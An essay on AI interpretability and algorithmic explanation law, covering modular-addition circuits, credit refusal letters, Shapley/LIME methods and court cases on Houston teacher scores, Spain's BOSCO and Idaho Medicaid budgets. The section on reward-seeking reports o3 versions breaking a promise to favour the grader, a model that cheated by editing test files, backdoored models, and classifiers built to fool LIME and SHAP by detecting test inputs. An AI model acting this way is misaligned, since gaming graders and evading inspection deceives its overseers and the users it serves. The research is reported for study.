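The method it had learned is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

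cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 240 and 180 degrees, these give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the values for 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. For the right answer the difference is zero, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

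The answers next to the correct one score almost as well. With 113 positions, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart and score 0.998. The network widens the gap by doing the sum on five circles at once, each with a different angle per step, and adding up the scores. The 12-hour clock shows how this helps with just two circles. On the second circle each hour is 150 degrees, so 8 + 6 lands at 300 degrees, which is again the position of 2.

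| Possible answer | Score with 30-degree steps | Score with 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the first circle alone, 2 beats its closest rivals by 0.13. With both circles it wins by 1.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Its performance fell to the level of guessing when they removed the five circles' contribution, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the small units that do the calculating, with short formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

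Someone who knew only the objective would have known that the network was supposed to add, and a test would have shown that it usually succeeded. Recovering the method explained why it succeeded on pairs it had never seen and when it had learned to do so. The circles formed gradually inside the network over thousands of passes while the error rates on both the training pairs and the others hardly moved, so an inspector who watched only the error rates would have concluded that nothing was happening.

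Formal knowledge of the training procedure explains part of this. The procedure also kept shrinking the weights, and the method that uses circles requires smaller weights than memorising the answers. Without this or some similar pressure, the networks never learned to add. But this detail is only an explanation to someone who knows what the two methods are.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks with the same objective often add by a different method, depending on details such as their width. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a simpler type of network uses about half as many circles as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 here instead of five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces the circles from random starting weights in a two-layer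 network. For this one task, researchers can now largely explain how the training recipe leads to the learned rule, which gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning.

Lillicrap and Kording could also reply that clock arithmetic, like noughts and crosses, already had a short rule that a network could learn. The example shows that a trained network can have a readable rule, but not that a network trained on most of the internet has one. Nanda and his co-authors cautioned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models solve much harder tasks.

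### How much of a large model researchers can read

By November 2026 nobody had done anything comparable for a large language model. Barez and colleagues report that current methods explain only a fraction of what such models do and usually scale poorly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many interesting results but no agreed framework, even though researchers can measure everything that happens inside a model.

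One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" that people can often name. One feature might be active when the text is about furniture and another when it is about explosives. Researchers then trace how some features affect others. Since 2024 they have been able to extract features from models with billions of weights. But training a related tool on a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the most advanced models have far more weights.

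The second network is also only a stand-in for the first and may reproduce its activity by a different calculation. Researchers can therefore find a mechanism in the stand-in that the original lacks, or miss one that the original has. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no mechanism for deception, although one could be in the other 70 per cent. They want such a team to state exactly which part it examined.

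Even a thorough analysis may not settle what a network is doing. Researchers have studied small networks that learn a family of tasks related to clock arithmetic. They published one account of the networks' method in 2023, a second in 2024 that argued the first was incomplete, and a third in 2025 that found both incomplete. Regulators should be wary of confident accounts of commercial networks when experts have disagreed for two years about such small ones.

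Researchers have had more success with narrow questions. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects whether a model's internal activity contains a particular kind of information. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which researchers had trained models to misbehave when given a hidden cue. Standard behavioural tests missed this, but the models' internal activity revealed it.

Anthropic has used similar tools on its own models, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing its grader, even where nobody had mentioned grading and the model's written reasoning did not refer to it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its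 reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did. Nobody could have got these findings about what a model has learned from the training objective, but each finding answers only one question.

### Whether a model pursues its task or its grade

A representation of the grader would matter a great deal if the model acted to get a high grade rather than to help the people it is supposed to serve. Ordinary testing has trouble detecting this, because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary on OpenAI's research blog, compares the problem to a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right, but as long as the coin stayed there,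 it appeared to have learned to collect the coin.

Their study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model learns about its grader's preferences. The team made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The team used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

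The documents had to state both the grader's preference and the users'. In early trials the team changed only one, and the model tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that learned the grader liked double quotation marks might then have used them in its code to please users.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single run of training by reward. None had received safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

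| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would look very honest to an inspector who tested it only while it took honesty to be what the grader wanted.

The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 sets of tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

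Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified the right aim, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested a version from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, that had learned in training to cheat by editing the tests that marked its code. On one choice of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

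The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The o3 versions also differed from the product OpenAI released. The team had to refine its documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method found nothing in a new model, it might have missed something.

Training a model for a high score from the grader might teach it to pursue that score, but knowing the objective is not enough to tell whether it has. The late version did behave as if it were pursuing the score, and a reader who took the objective at face value would have predicted its behaviour better than one who trusted the developers' intentions. But the early version came from the same run and was much less sensitive to the grader. The models that learned to choose A had also trained for a high score, and they went on choosing A when it would have lost them marks.

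Other details of the training might help predict what a network learns. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because seeking a high score helps in every task, while a shortcut like "choose A" works only in some. If experiments confirm this, a list of the training tasks could reveal more than the objective does.

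### What a regulator could ask for next

A regulator who received only a language model's training objective would learn very little, because most providers could truthfully say that they trained their model to predict the next word and then to earn high scores from graders. The AI Act rightly also requires providers to document the data and the training process.

A specific objective is still useful to know because it suggests what might have gone wrong. A regulator who knew that a model was rewarded for passing tests and could edit the test files would know to check whether it had cheated as Redwood's model did.

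The regulator could then ask for tests on cases where the suspected rules give different answers. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on past loans, and most of the defaults come from one branch. The network might have learned to recognise risky borrowers or the branch. The training objective is the same either way, and the error rate on other past loans may be too. If the bank rescores the same applicants with only the branch changed, the results will help to show which rule the network learned. The bank should test the exact network it uses, since another training run might have produced a different rule.

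Someone has to think of the right comparison first. McCoy and colleagues knew which shortcuts language models tend to take, and few regulators will know as much about every system they supervise. Probes and features could suggest things to test, even if they cannot yet explain a whole model. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release a model without complete interpretability if it meets strict practical thresholds, except in high-stakes uses. Many of the decisions that the law requires to be explained would probably count as high-stakes.

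Even a well-chosen test of the most capable language models may mislead. Højmark and colleagues show a model that detected that it was choosing between the grader and users, and sided with users because graders would reward that. A bank's credit model cannot detect that a regulator is testing it, so a simple change of branch can still be an informative test.

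## Whether accurate reasons can be drawn from a complex model

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, long before most of them used machine learning. They must identify the facts that mattered most in the applicant's case, so sending the formula would not be enough. The law does not require an intuitive account, because lenders need not explain why a fact counted against the applicant. With a complex model, it is not obvious that anyone can accurately identify which facts mattered most.

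### What the refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. Its section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, generally requires a lender to announce its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

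The bank in the earlier example therefore could not just write that the applicant scored 53 and needed 60. It also could not comply by disclosing its objective function and error rate, because these are the same for every applicant and cannot be specific reasons for one refusal.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The lender must choose the reasons from the factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one. But it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

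A letter like this can name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. In the 1970s scoring system that Selbst and Barocas describe, newcomers and long-term residents both outscored the people in between. Someone refused after two years' residence could have received a letter listing "length of residence" without learning whether they had stayed too long or too briefly.

The commentary requires more honesty than Górski's approach, which would have let a bank justify a refusal by its policy on debts even if its staff had looked only at the score. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, an American lender must take its reasons from the facts in the score.

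Congress wanted the letters to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The applicant whose debts the bank recorded as 10 instead of 5 would have a reason to check the figure if the letter listed "debts". The letter would not include the figure, so the applicant would still have to find out what the bank had on file.

### What became of the circulars

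The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022). A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so the lender had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

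The CFPB's next circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), addresses vague or misleading reasons. In one example, an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of the type of shop they used.

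The agency withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the notice of withdrawal did not criticise any specific interpretation. The agency suspended its use of the guidance while it reviewed each document, and planned to leave most enforcement to others.

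Regulation B's duty to give reasons remained in force. The circulars could not have created duties, because the CFPB had described them as policy statements that imposed no legal requirements. Much of their content repeated the regulation and its commentary. For example, the commentary on the CFPB's sample letters already barred lenders from ticking the closest reason on the checklist when it was not the real one. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce consumer finance law.

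The warning about after-the-fact explanations is different, because neither the section on refusals nor its commentary mentions them. A court could still require lenders to validate their explanation software on the grounds that reasons must be accurate, but current CFPB guidance no longer includes this requirement.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them changes the duty to give reasons, but the disparate impact amendment affects how useful those reasons are. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a neutral-looking rule no longer breaches the regulation merely because it disadvantages a protected group, although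 some state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still forbid it. The lawsuit Selbst and Barocas imagined over a lender's use of social media data would now be harder to win under ECOA. Applicants would need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, so an accurate record of its reasons could matter more to them than before.

### Ranking the reasons for one refusal

To write the letter, the bank has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. Suppose a typical approved borrower has an income of 50, debts of 4 and six years at the same address, and scores 83 under the linear formula. The refused applicant had an income of 40, debts of 10 and two years, and scored 53. The formula divides the 30-point gap exactly:

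- income: 10 less × 0.5 = 5 points
- debts: 6 more × 1.5 = 9 points
- years at address: 4 fewer × 4 = 16 points

The bank would list length of residence first, then debts, then income.

The CFPB describes two ways of doing this, neither of which uses a typical approved borrower. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among everyone who applied. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. With invented averages for the two groups, the same applicant gets these shortfalls:

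| Compared with | Their income, debts and years | Their score | Income | Debts | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved borrower | 50, 4, 6 | 83 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Average of all applicants | 45, 6, 5 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Average just above the cut-off | 54, 8, 1.5 | 61 | 7 | 3 | −2 |

In this example, the people who narrowly passed had higher incomes than the applicant but had moved more recently. Compared with them, the applicant lost most on income, and two years at the address counted slightly in the applicant's favour. But compared with all applicants, length of residence was the main reason.

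The regulation permits both comparisons, so the bank could lawfully send either list. If recent immigrants had complained about the use of length of residence, the bank might prefer the list that leaves it out. The applicant would have no way of knowing that another lawful letter was possible. The choice of comparison is therefore a problem even for a three-term formula that anyone can read.

### When two facts work together

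Both of the CFPB's methods rely on each fact having its own points. Suppose the bank finds that a high income is a better sign among people who have stayed at one address, and replaces the separate terms for income and years with their product:

score = 40 − 1.5 × debts + 0.25 × income × years at address

The applicant now scores 40 − 15 + 20 = 45, and the typical approved borrower scores 40 − 6 + 75 = 109. Debts still account for 9 points of the gap. The other 55 come from income and years together, and the bank has to choose how to divide them between the two.

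One way is to turn the applicant into the typical borrower by swapping one value at a time and recording how much the score rises. The result depends on the order:

| | Points if income is swapped first | Points if years are swapped first |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 15 |
| Years at address | 50 | 40 |
| Debts | 9 | 9 |

An extra 10 of income adds 0.25 × 10 × 2 = 5 points for someone with two years at an address, but 0.25 × 10 × 6 = 15 for someone with six. The second reason in the letter is therefore debts in one column and income in the other. Ten of the points arise only when both income and years at the address change, so they cannot be attributed to either one alone.

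The usual solution comes from the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how partners could divide the proceeds of a joint venture when each one's contribution depends on the others. Applied to a score, his method averages over every possible order:

share of a fact = average over all orders of (score just after swapping it − score just before)

Three facts can be swapped in six orders. Income comes before years in three of them and after years in the other three, so its share is (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 points. Years get 45 points and debts get 9, so the three shares add up to the full 64. Income becomes the second reason, one point ahead of debts.

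Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole gap. Facts that play the same role must get the same share, and a fact that never changes the score must get nothing. Finally, if a score is the sum of two other scores, a fact's share must be the sum of its shares in those two.

These are sensible conditions for dividing something fairly, but nothing in the bank's loan records shows that the ten joint points should be split equally. If income got fewer than four of them, debts would be the second reason. Shapley averaging also does not determine which comparison to use, and the earlier table showed how much that choice can matter.

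Twenty facts can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs use shortcuts or samples. SHAP, the best-known software for this, has fast methods for ensembles of trees, and the bank could use it on its forest of 500. The bank would still have to decide whether to explain the score or the decision. Under the original linear formula, giving the applicant the typical borrower's income raises the score only to 58, which is still a refusal. Giving them the typical debts instead raises it to 62, and the typical years to 69, both approvals. If the bank counts a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1 and averages those values instead of the scores, debts and years each account for half of the refusal and income for none of it. Income lowered the applicant's score by five points, yet on this calculation it was not a reason for the refusal. Regulation B requires reasons for the "action taken",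 which suggests explaining the decision, but the two methods in the commentary compare scores.

Swapping values can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Some versions of Shapley averaging avoid this by filling in values that usually occur together, but they can then assign a share to a fact the model never uses. If a model uses time at address but not age, for example, age might still appear among the reasons because older people tend to have lived longer at one address. An American lender could not lawfully list age in its letter in that case, because the reasons must relate only to facts it scored.

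For this applicant, the choice of method affects the second reason much more than the first. Under the product formula, swapping only the years raises the score from 45 to 85. Swapping both income and debts raises it to 59, one point short. As long as the bank compares the applicant with this typical borrower, length of residence is the main reason in every order, whether the bank explains the score or the decision.

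### A lender that chooses its own explanation

LIME, a common alternative to Shapley's averages, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and runs them through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and treats the largest terms in that formula as the reasons. Someone has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original.

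Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), interviewed 25 data scientists and found that most had often seen methods for explaining a model's predictions disagree about the same prediction. A developer trying to fix a model can tolerate this, because the developer can investigate the disagreement and has every reason to want the truth.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues examine cases where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as when a lender explains a refusal to an applicant. The lender builds the model and picks the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. Several explanations may be technically defensible, and there is usually no agreed correct one to check them against, so the lender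 can send the one least likely to cause trouble. Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations cannot provide the transparency lawmakers want from them in such cases.

A lender could go further and deceive the software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, shows how. Both programs feed a model artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that decided real cases by race or gender but switched to some innocent fact when they detected an artificial record. The explanations then pointed to that fact. Volkswagen's engine software similarly changed its behaviour when it detected a laboratory test. A regulator would be more likely to catch such a model by comparing decisions about similar real people than by reading the explanations.

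Shapley's method can also mislead even when used honestly. In *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) construct small yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant fact gets a larger share than relevant ones, even though the calculation is exact. They designed these models to make the point, so the examples are not evidence of how often this happens in lending.

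The CFPB could reduce the disagreement between methods, which Babic and Cohen also object to, by prescribing one method and one comparison group. This would stop lenders from picking the method that suits them and let applicants compare letters from different banks. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, like the split of the ten joint points. The CFPB would also need to define what counts as a single fact, because a lender could otherwise divide "debts" into six items, each too small to reach the top four. The commentary deliberately leaves the method open, which made more sense when lenders mostly used points tables.

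### Rudin's case for interpretable models only

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use interpretable models so that they don't have to reconstruct their reasons. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, one could use the explanation to decide and would not need the model. An explanation that does not match perfectly is wrong about some people. If it agreed with the bank's forest for 90 per cent of applicants, one applicant in ten would be given an explanation based on a rule that would have treated them differently.

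Many people accept this because they assume complex models are more accurate. Rudin thinks this assumption is often false for tables of meaningful facts, such as a credit file. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the tool that produced the risk score in *State v. Loomis*. On records from Broward County, Florida, a short rule predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

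Rudin also makes a general argument from Breiman's discovery that very different models can be about equally accurate. If many models fit the data nearly as well as the best one, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Finding it may take much more computing and expert work than training a forest, but the developer has to do that work, not the applicant.

She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should use an inscrutable model when an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who sells an inscrutable model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for complex models in banks is similar, because a firm would have to show that the complex model was significantly better.

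The evidence on accuracy partly supports her. An additive model gives each fact its own curve of points and adds up the results. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Joanna Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team entered a FICO credit competition with an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best complex ones the team had tried.

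The simple model that Blattner and colleagues tested on American credit data did much worse than the complex one. This may be because they used a basic linear regression, whereas Rudin's team had searched hard for a good interpretable model. It may also be because the lender they studied had hundreds of facts about each borrower, whereas FICO had given competitors a short list of summary facts prepared by experts, which left less room for a complex model to do better. Liu and colleagues' ten rules were slightly less accurate than the full ensemble, which puts their result between the other two.

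Even a small loss of accuracy can affect many people. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes, and the people affected will not know that another model would have treated them correctly. This risk is a good reason to measure any loss in each case, as Rudin's milder proposal would require, rather than assume there will be one.

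Her approach ensures that the reasons come from the actual rule, but it does not determine their order. The product formula is easy to read, with two terms after the starting 40 points, yet its second reason depended on which value the bank swapped first. An additive model avoids that problem because no two facts share points. It also fits Regulation B well, since the commentary's methods assume this kind of score. The bank would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

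### A theorem about simple explanations

Rudin's remark that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary has a mathematical counterpart. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model and its explanation as two rules, each of which gives an output for every possible input. The complexity of a rule, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. The theorem is:

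if K(explanation) < K(model) − c, the two rules give different outputs for at least one input

Here c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof takes a few lines. If the two rules agreed on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

For the bank, this means any list of rules significantly simpler than the forest must be wrong about at least one possible applicant. But "simpler" has an unusual meaning here, by which a forest of 500 identical trees would be no more complex than one tree, because a program could store the tree once. In general nobody can calculate K, so the bank could not establish how complex its own forest was.

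A program can be short without anyone understanding it. The collision avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table, but a much shorter program could reproduce that table from the engineers' cost function, model and optimisation method. By Rao's measure, that program explains the table perfectly. Yet the engineers already had the formal knowledge it contains when the system's repeated reversals surprised them.

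The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might concern an applicant who will never exist, and for a numerical score the disagreement might be tiny. The proof therefore does not show that the error must stop being negligible once a model is complex enough. Rao relies on that claim to conclude that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. Suppose the bank added a different random adjustment of up to 0.01 points to each possible applicant's score. The model would become enormously complex, yet the original three-term formula would still give everyone's score to within 0.01 points. The decision could differ only for people within 0.01 points of the cut-off.

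Some rules have no accurate short explanation. If someone chose yes or no at random for each possible input, any description much shorter than the full list of answers would almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of them. Rao claims this even for descriptions nearly as long as the list, which is too strong. A description that gave the right answer for 60 per cent of the inputs and "no" for the rest would be wrong about only about 20 per cent. The proof's counting argument works for descriptions up to roughly 18 per cent of the list's length. But a useful credit model is far from random, because it predicts repayment by finding patterns, and patterns make shorter descriptions possible.

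Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near one case. The proof covers models whose output changes gradually, so it does not apply directly to a forest, whose score can jump when an applicant's income passes a branching point. An American refusal letter provides even less than an explanation of one case, because a list such as "length of residence, debts" does not predict the outcome for anyone. The theorem therefore places no limit on the list's accuracy.

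For the same reason, the theorem is less of a problem for European law than Rao suggests. Rao thinks Article 13 of the AI Act may make contradictory demands, because deployers must be able to interpret the output of an accurate and complex system. But repayment figures for each score would let a deployer interpret the output to some extent without a simplified copy of the model.

Rao advises that a regulation requiring explanations should state how much error it allows, and for what purpose. This advice does not depend on the impossibility claim. Regulation B requires reasons to be accurate but gives no test of accuracy. The CFPB could ask lenders to take a sample of refusals, replace the facts named in each letter with those of typical approved borrowers, and report how often the decision changed. Under the product formula, a letter that named only length of residence would pass, but one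 that named income and debts would fail because the applicant would still score 59 with both replaced.

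## Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

People who want more than formal knowledge often argue that people need an explanation to contest a decision or catch a mistake in it. Court cases only partly support this. In Houston and Spain, the people challenging an algorithm asked for the formula itself. In Idaho, the challengers had most of the formula and still could not use it.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

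From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with secret software called EVAAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas gives the method in outline. SAS compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

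index = (pupils' average growth − state average) / standard error

Suppose the standard error is 1.5. A teacher whose pupils fell 2.98 points short of the average has an index of −1.99 and is rated "below". If the pupils had fallen 3.02 points short, the index would be −2.01 and the rating "well below". The difference mattered because the district counted teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective, and from 2012 it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of those teachers.

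Nine teachers and their union sued. The district had given teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. But SAS would not show its code even to the district. The district never audited the scores and admitted that no teacher could reproduce a score. The union's expert, who saw far more of the code than a teacher could, also failed to reproduce the scores.

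Finding a mistake would not have helped a teacher much either. The district told teachers that correcting one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, inferred that a teacher would need the data behind every score to be sure their own was correct.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. By the same reasoning, Smith found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, which put them at risk of losing their jobs by mistake, without due process. In his view, a public body that cannot give people due process while using a secret algorithm has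 to drop the policy, but the company can keep its secret. He did not order SAS to publish anything. His ruling allowed the claim to go to trial and was not a final verdict.

The teachers already had an intuitive explanation for a low score, that their pupils had improved less than average, but no way to check whether it was true. With cryptographic proofs of the kind Kroll and colleagues propose, SAS could have shown that it ran the same program for everyone, but not that the test results were correct.

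The teachers also made a substantive claim that using the scores was irrational, because they were biased against teachers of certain classes, varied widely from year to year and disagreed with other measures of good teaching. Smith rejected this claim without deciding whether the scores were any good. The constitutional test lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The ruling therefore protects people much better against calculation errors than against a bad formula. On its reasoning, Houston could have kept using a weak formula to dismiss teachers if it had let them check the calculation.

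The case ended in a settlement in October 2017, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers announced in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had agreed to pay 237,000 dollars in legal costs and not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. The president of the Houston union said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

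### An electricity discount and its source code

Some Spanish households can get 35 or 50 per cent off part of their electricity bill, mostly because their income is low. The electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, a government program, which returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. In its judgment of 11 September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*), Spain's Supreme Court noted that BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone does not qualify.

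Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for the specification, test results and source code of the BOSCO program in 2018. The government eventually released a document describing what the program does and another listing typical applicants and how it would treat each one, but withheld the code.

Civio told the courts that it had found two errors without seeing the code. It said that BOSCO refused the discount to widows and asked large families for consent that the law did not require. Anyone could look for errors like these by comparing the program's behaviour with the published rules on who qualifies. The first court to hear the case read the two documents as evidence that BOSCO worked correctly and called the allegation unfounded. The Supreme Court reported the errors as Civio's claim and did not decide whether they existed.

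The government's lawyer argued against releasing the code on the reasonable ground that people refused the discount only have to show that they meet the conditions in the law, whatever went wrong inside the program. This works for applicants who know the law and have the patience to complain, but they do not learn which condition they supposedly failed. The Supreme Court also pointed out that an automatic program multiplies its errors, and if BOSCO does refuse widows, one widow's successful complaint will not help the others.

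The Court held that people see the code in order to check that the program faithfully applies the legal conditions. A description of how BOSCO functions was not enough, because nobody could use it to confirm exactly what the program does. The judges gave weight to Civio's role as a watchdog and to the absence of any independent authority supervising such programs. They gave little weight to the government's copyright, since the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. They also refused to treat the security risk as decisive, because releasing any program's code carries some risk, so the same argument would keep every program's code secret.

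Six months earlier, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice had held that giving a refused customer a complex formula did not adequately explain the decision. The two rulings are compatible because Civio wanted to read the code on behalf of everyone who applies, rather than to have one person's refusal explained. The Spanish judges said that the GDPR's duty to explain differs from a duty to hand over code.

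Civio says the judgment now applies to any program public bodies use that affects citizens. This slightly overstates its reach, since the Court said only that transparency may sometimes require access to the code. Like the Italian ruling on teachers' posts, the judgment would also be less useful for a system that learns from data, such as a random forest. No statute sets out the rules such a system follows, so a programmer can't compare it with the law line by line, as they can with BOSCO.

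The Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. Civio has since published an English translation of the judgment, but its announcement, *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, does not mention having received the code.

### A formula that people had and could not use

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho were receiving care at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor recorded what each person could do, and a computer program used the answers to set a budget for their care. In 2011 the state cut many of these budgets, some by as much as 42 per cent, according to the class action complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group. According to the group's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state called the reasons trade secrets. Participants sued in January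 2012.

The formula turned out to be simple. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, gives part of one plaintiff's calculation:

- starting amount: 24,476.75 dollars
- adjustment for age: −3,190.68
- adjustment for living situation: +8,881.87

These add up to 30,167.94 dollars, and further additions and subtractions for other needs gave the final budget. People received a copy of this calculation and of the assessor's form with the notice of their budget. This made the calculation about as open as the bank's linear formula would be if the bank sent each applicant the weights and their own figures.

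The courts still found the notices inadequate because the reasons for a budget reduction were not specified. Someone could read that "assistance" with using the toilet added a certain sum without realising that the previous year's assessor had written "total support", which added more. To dispute the cut, that person needed to know what had changed and what evidence the assessor had for the change.

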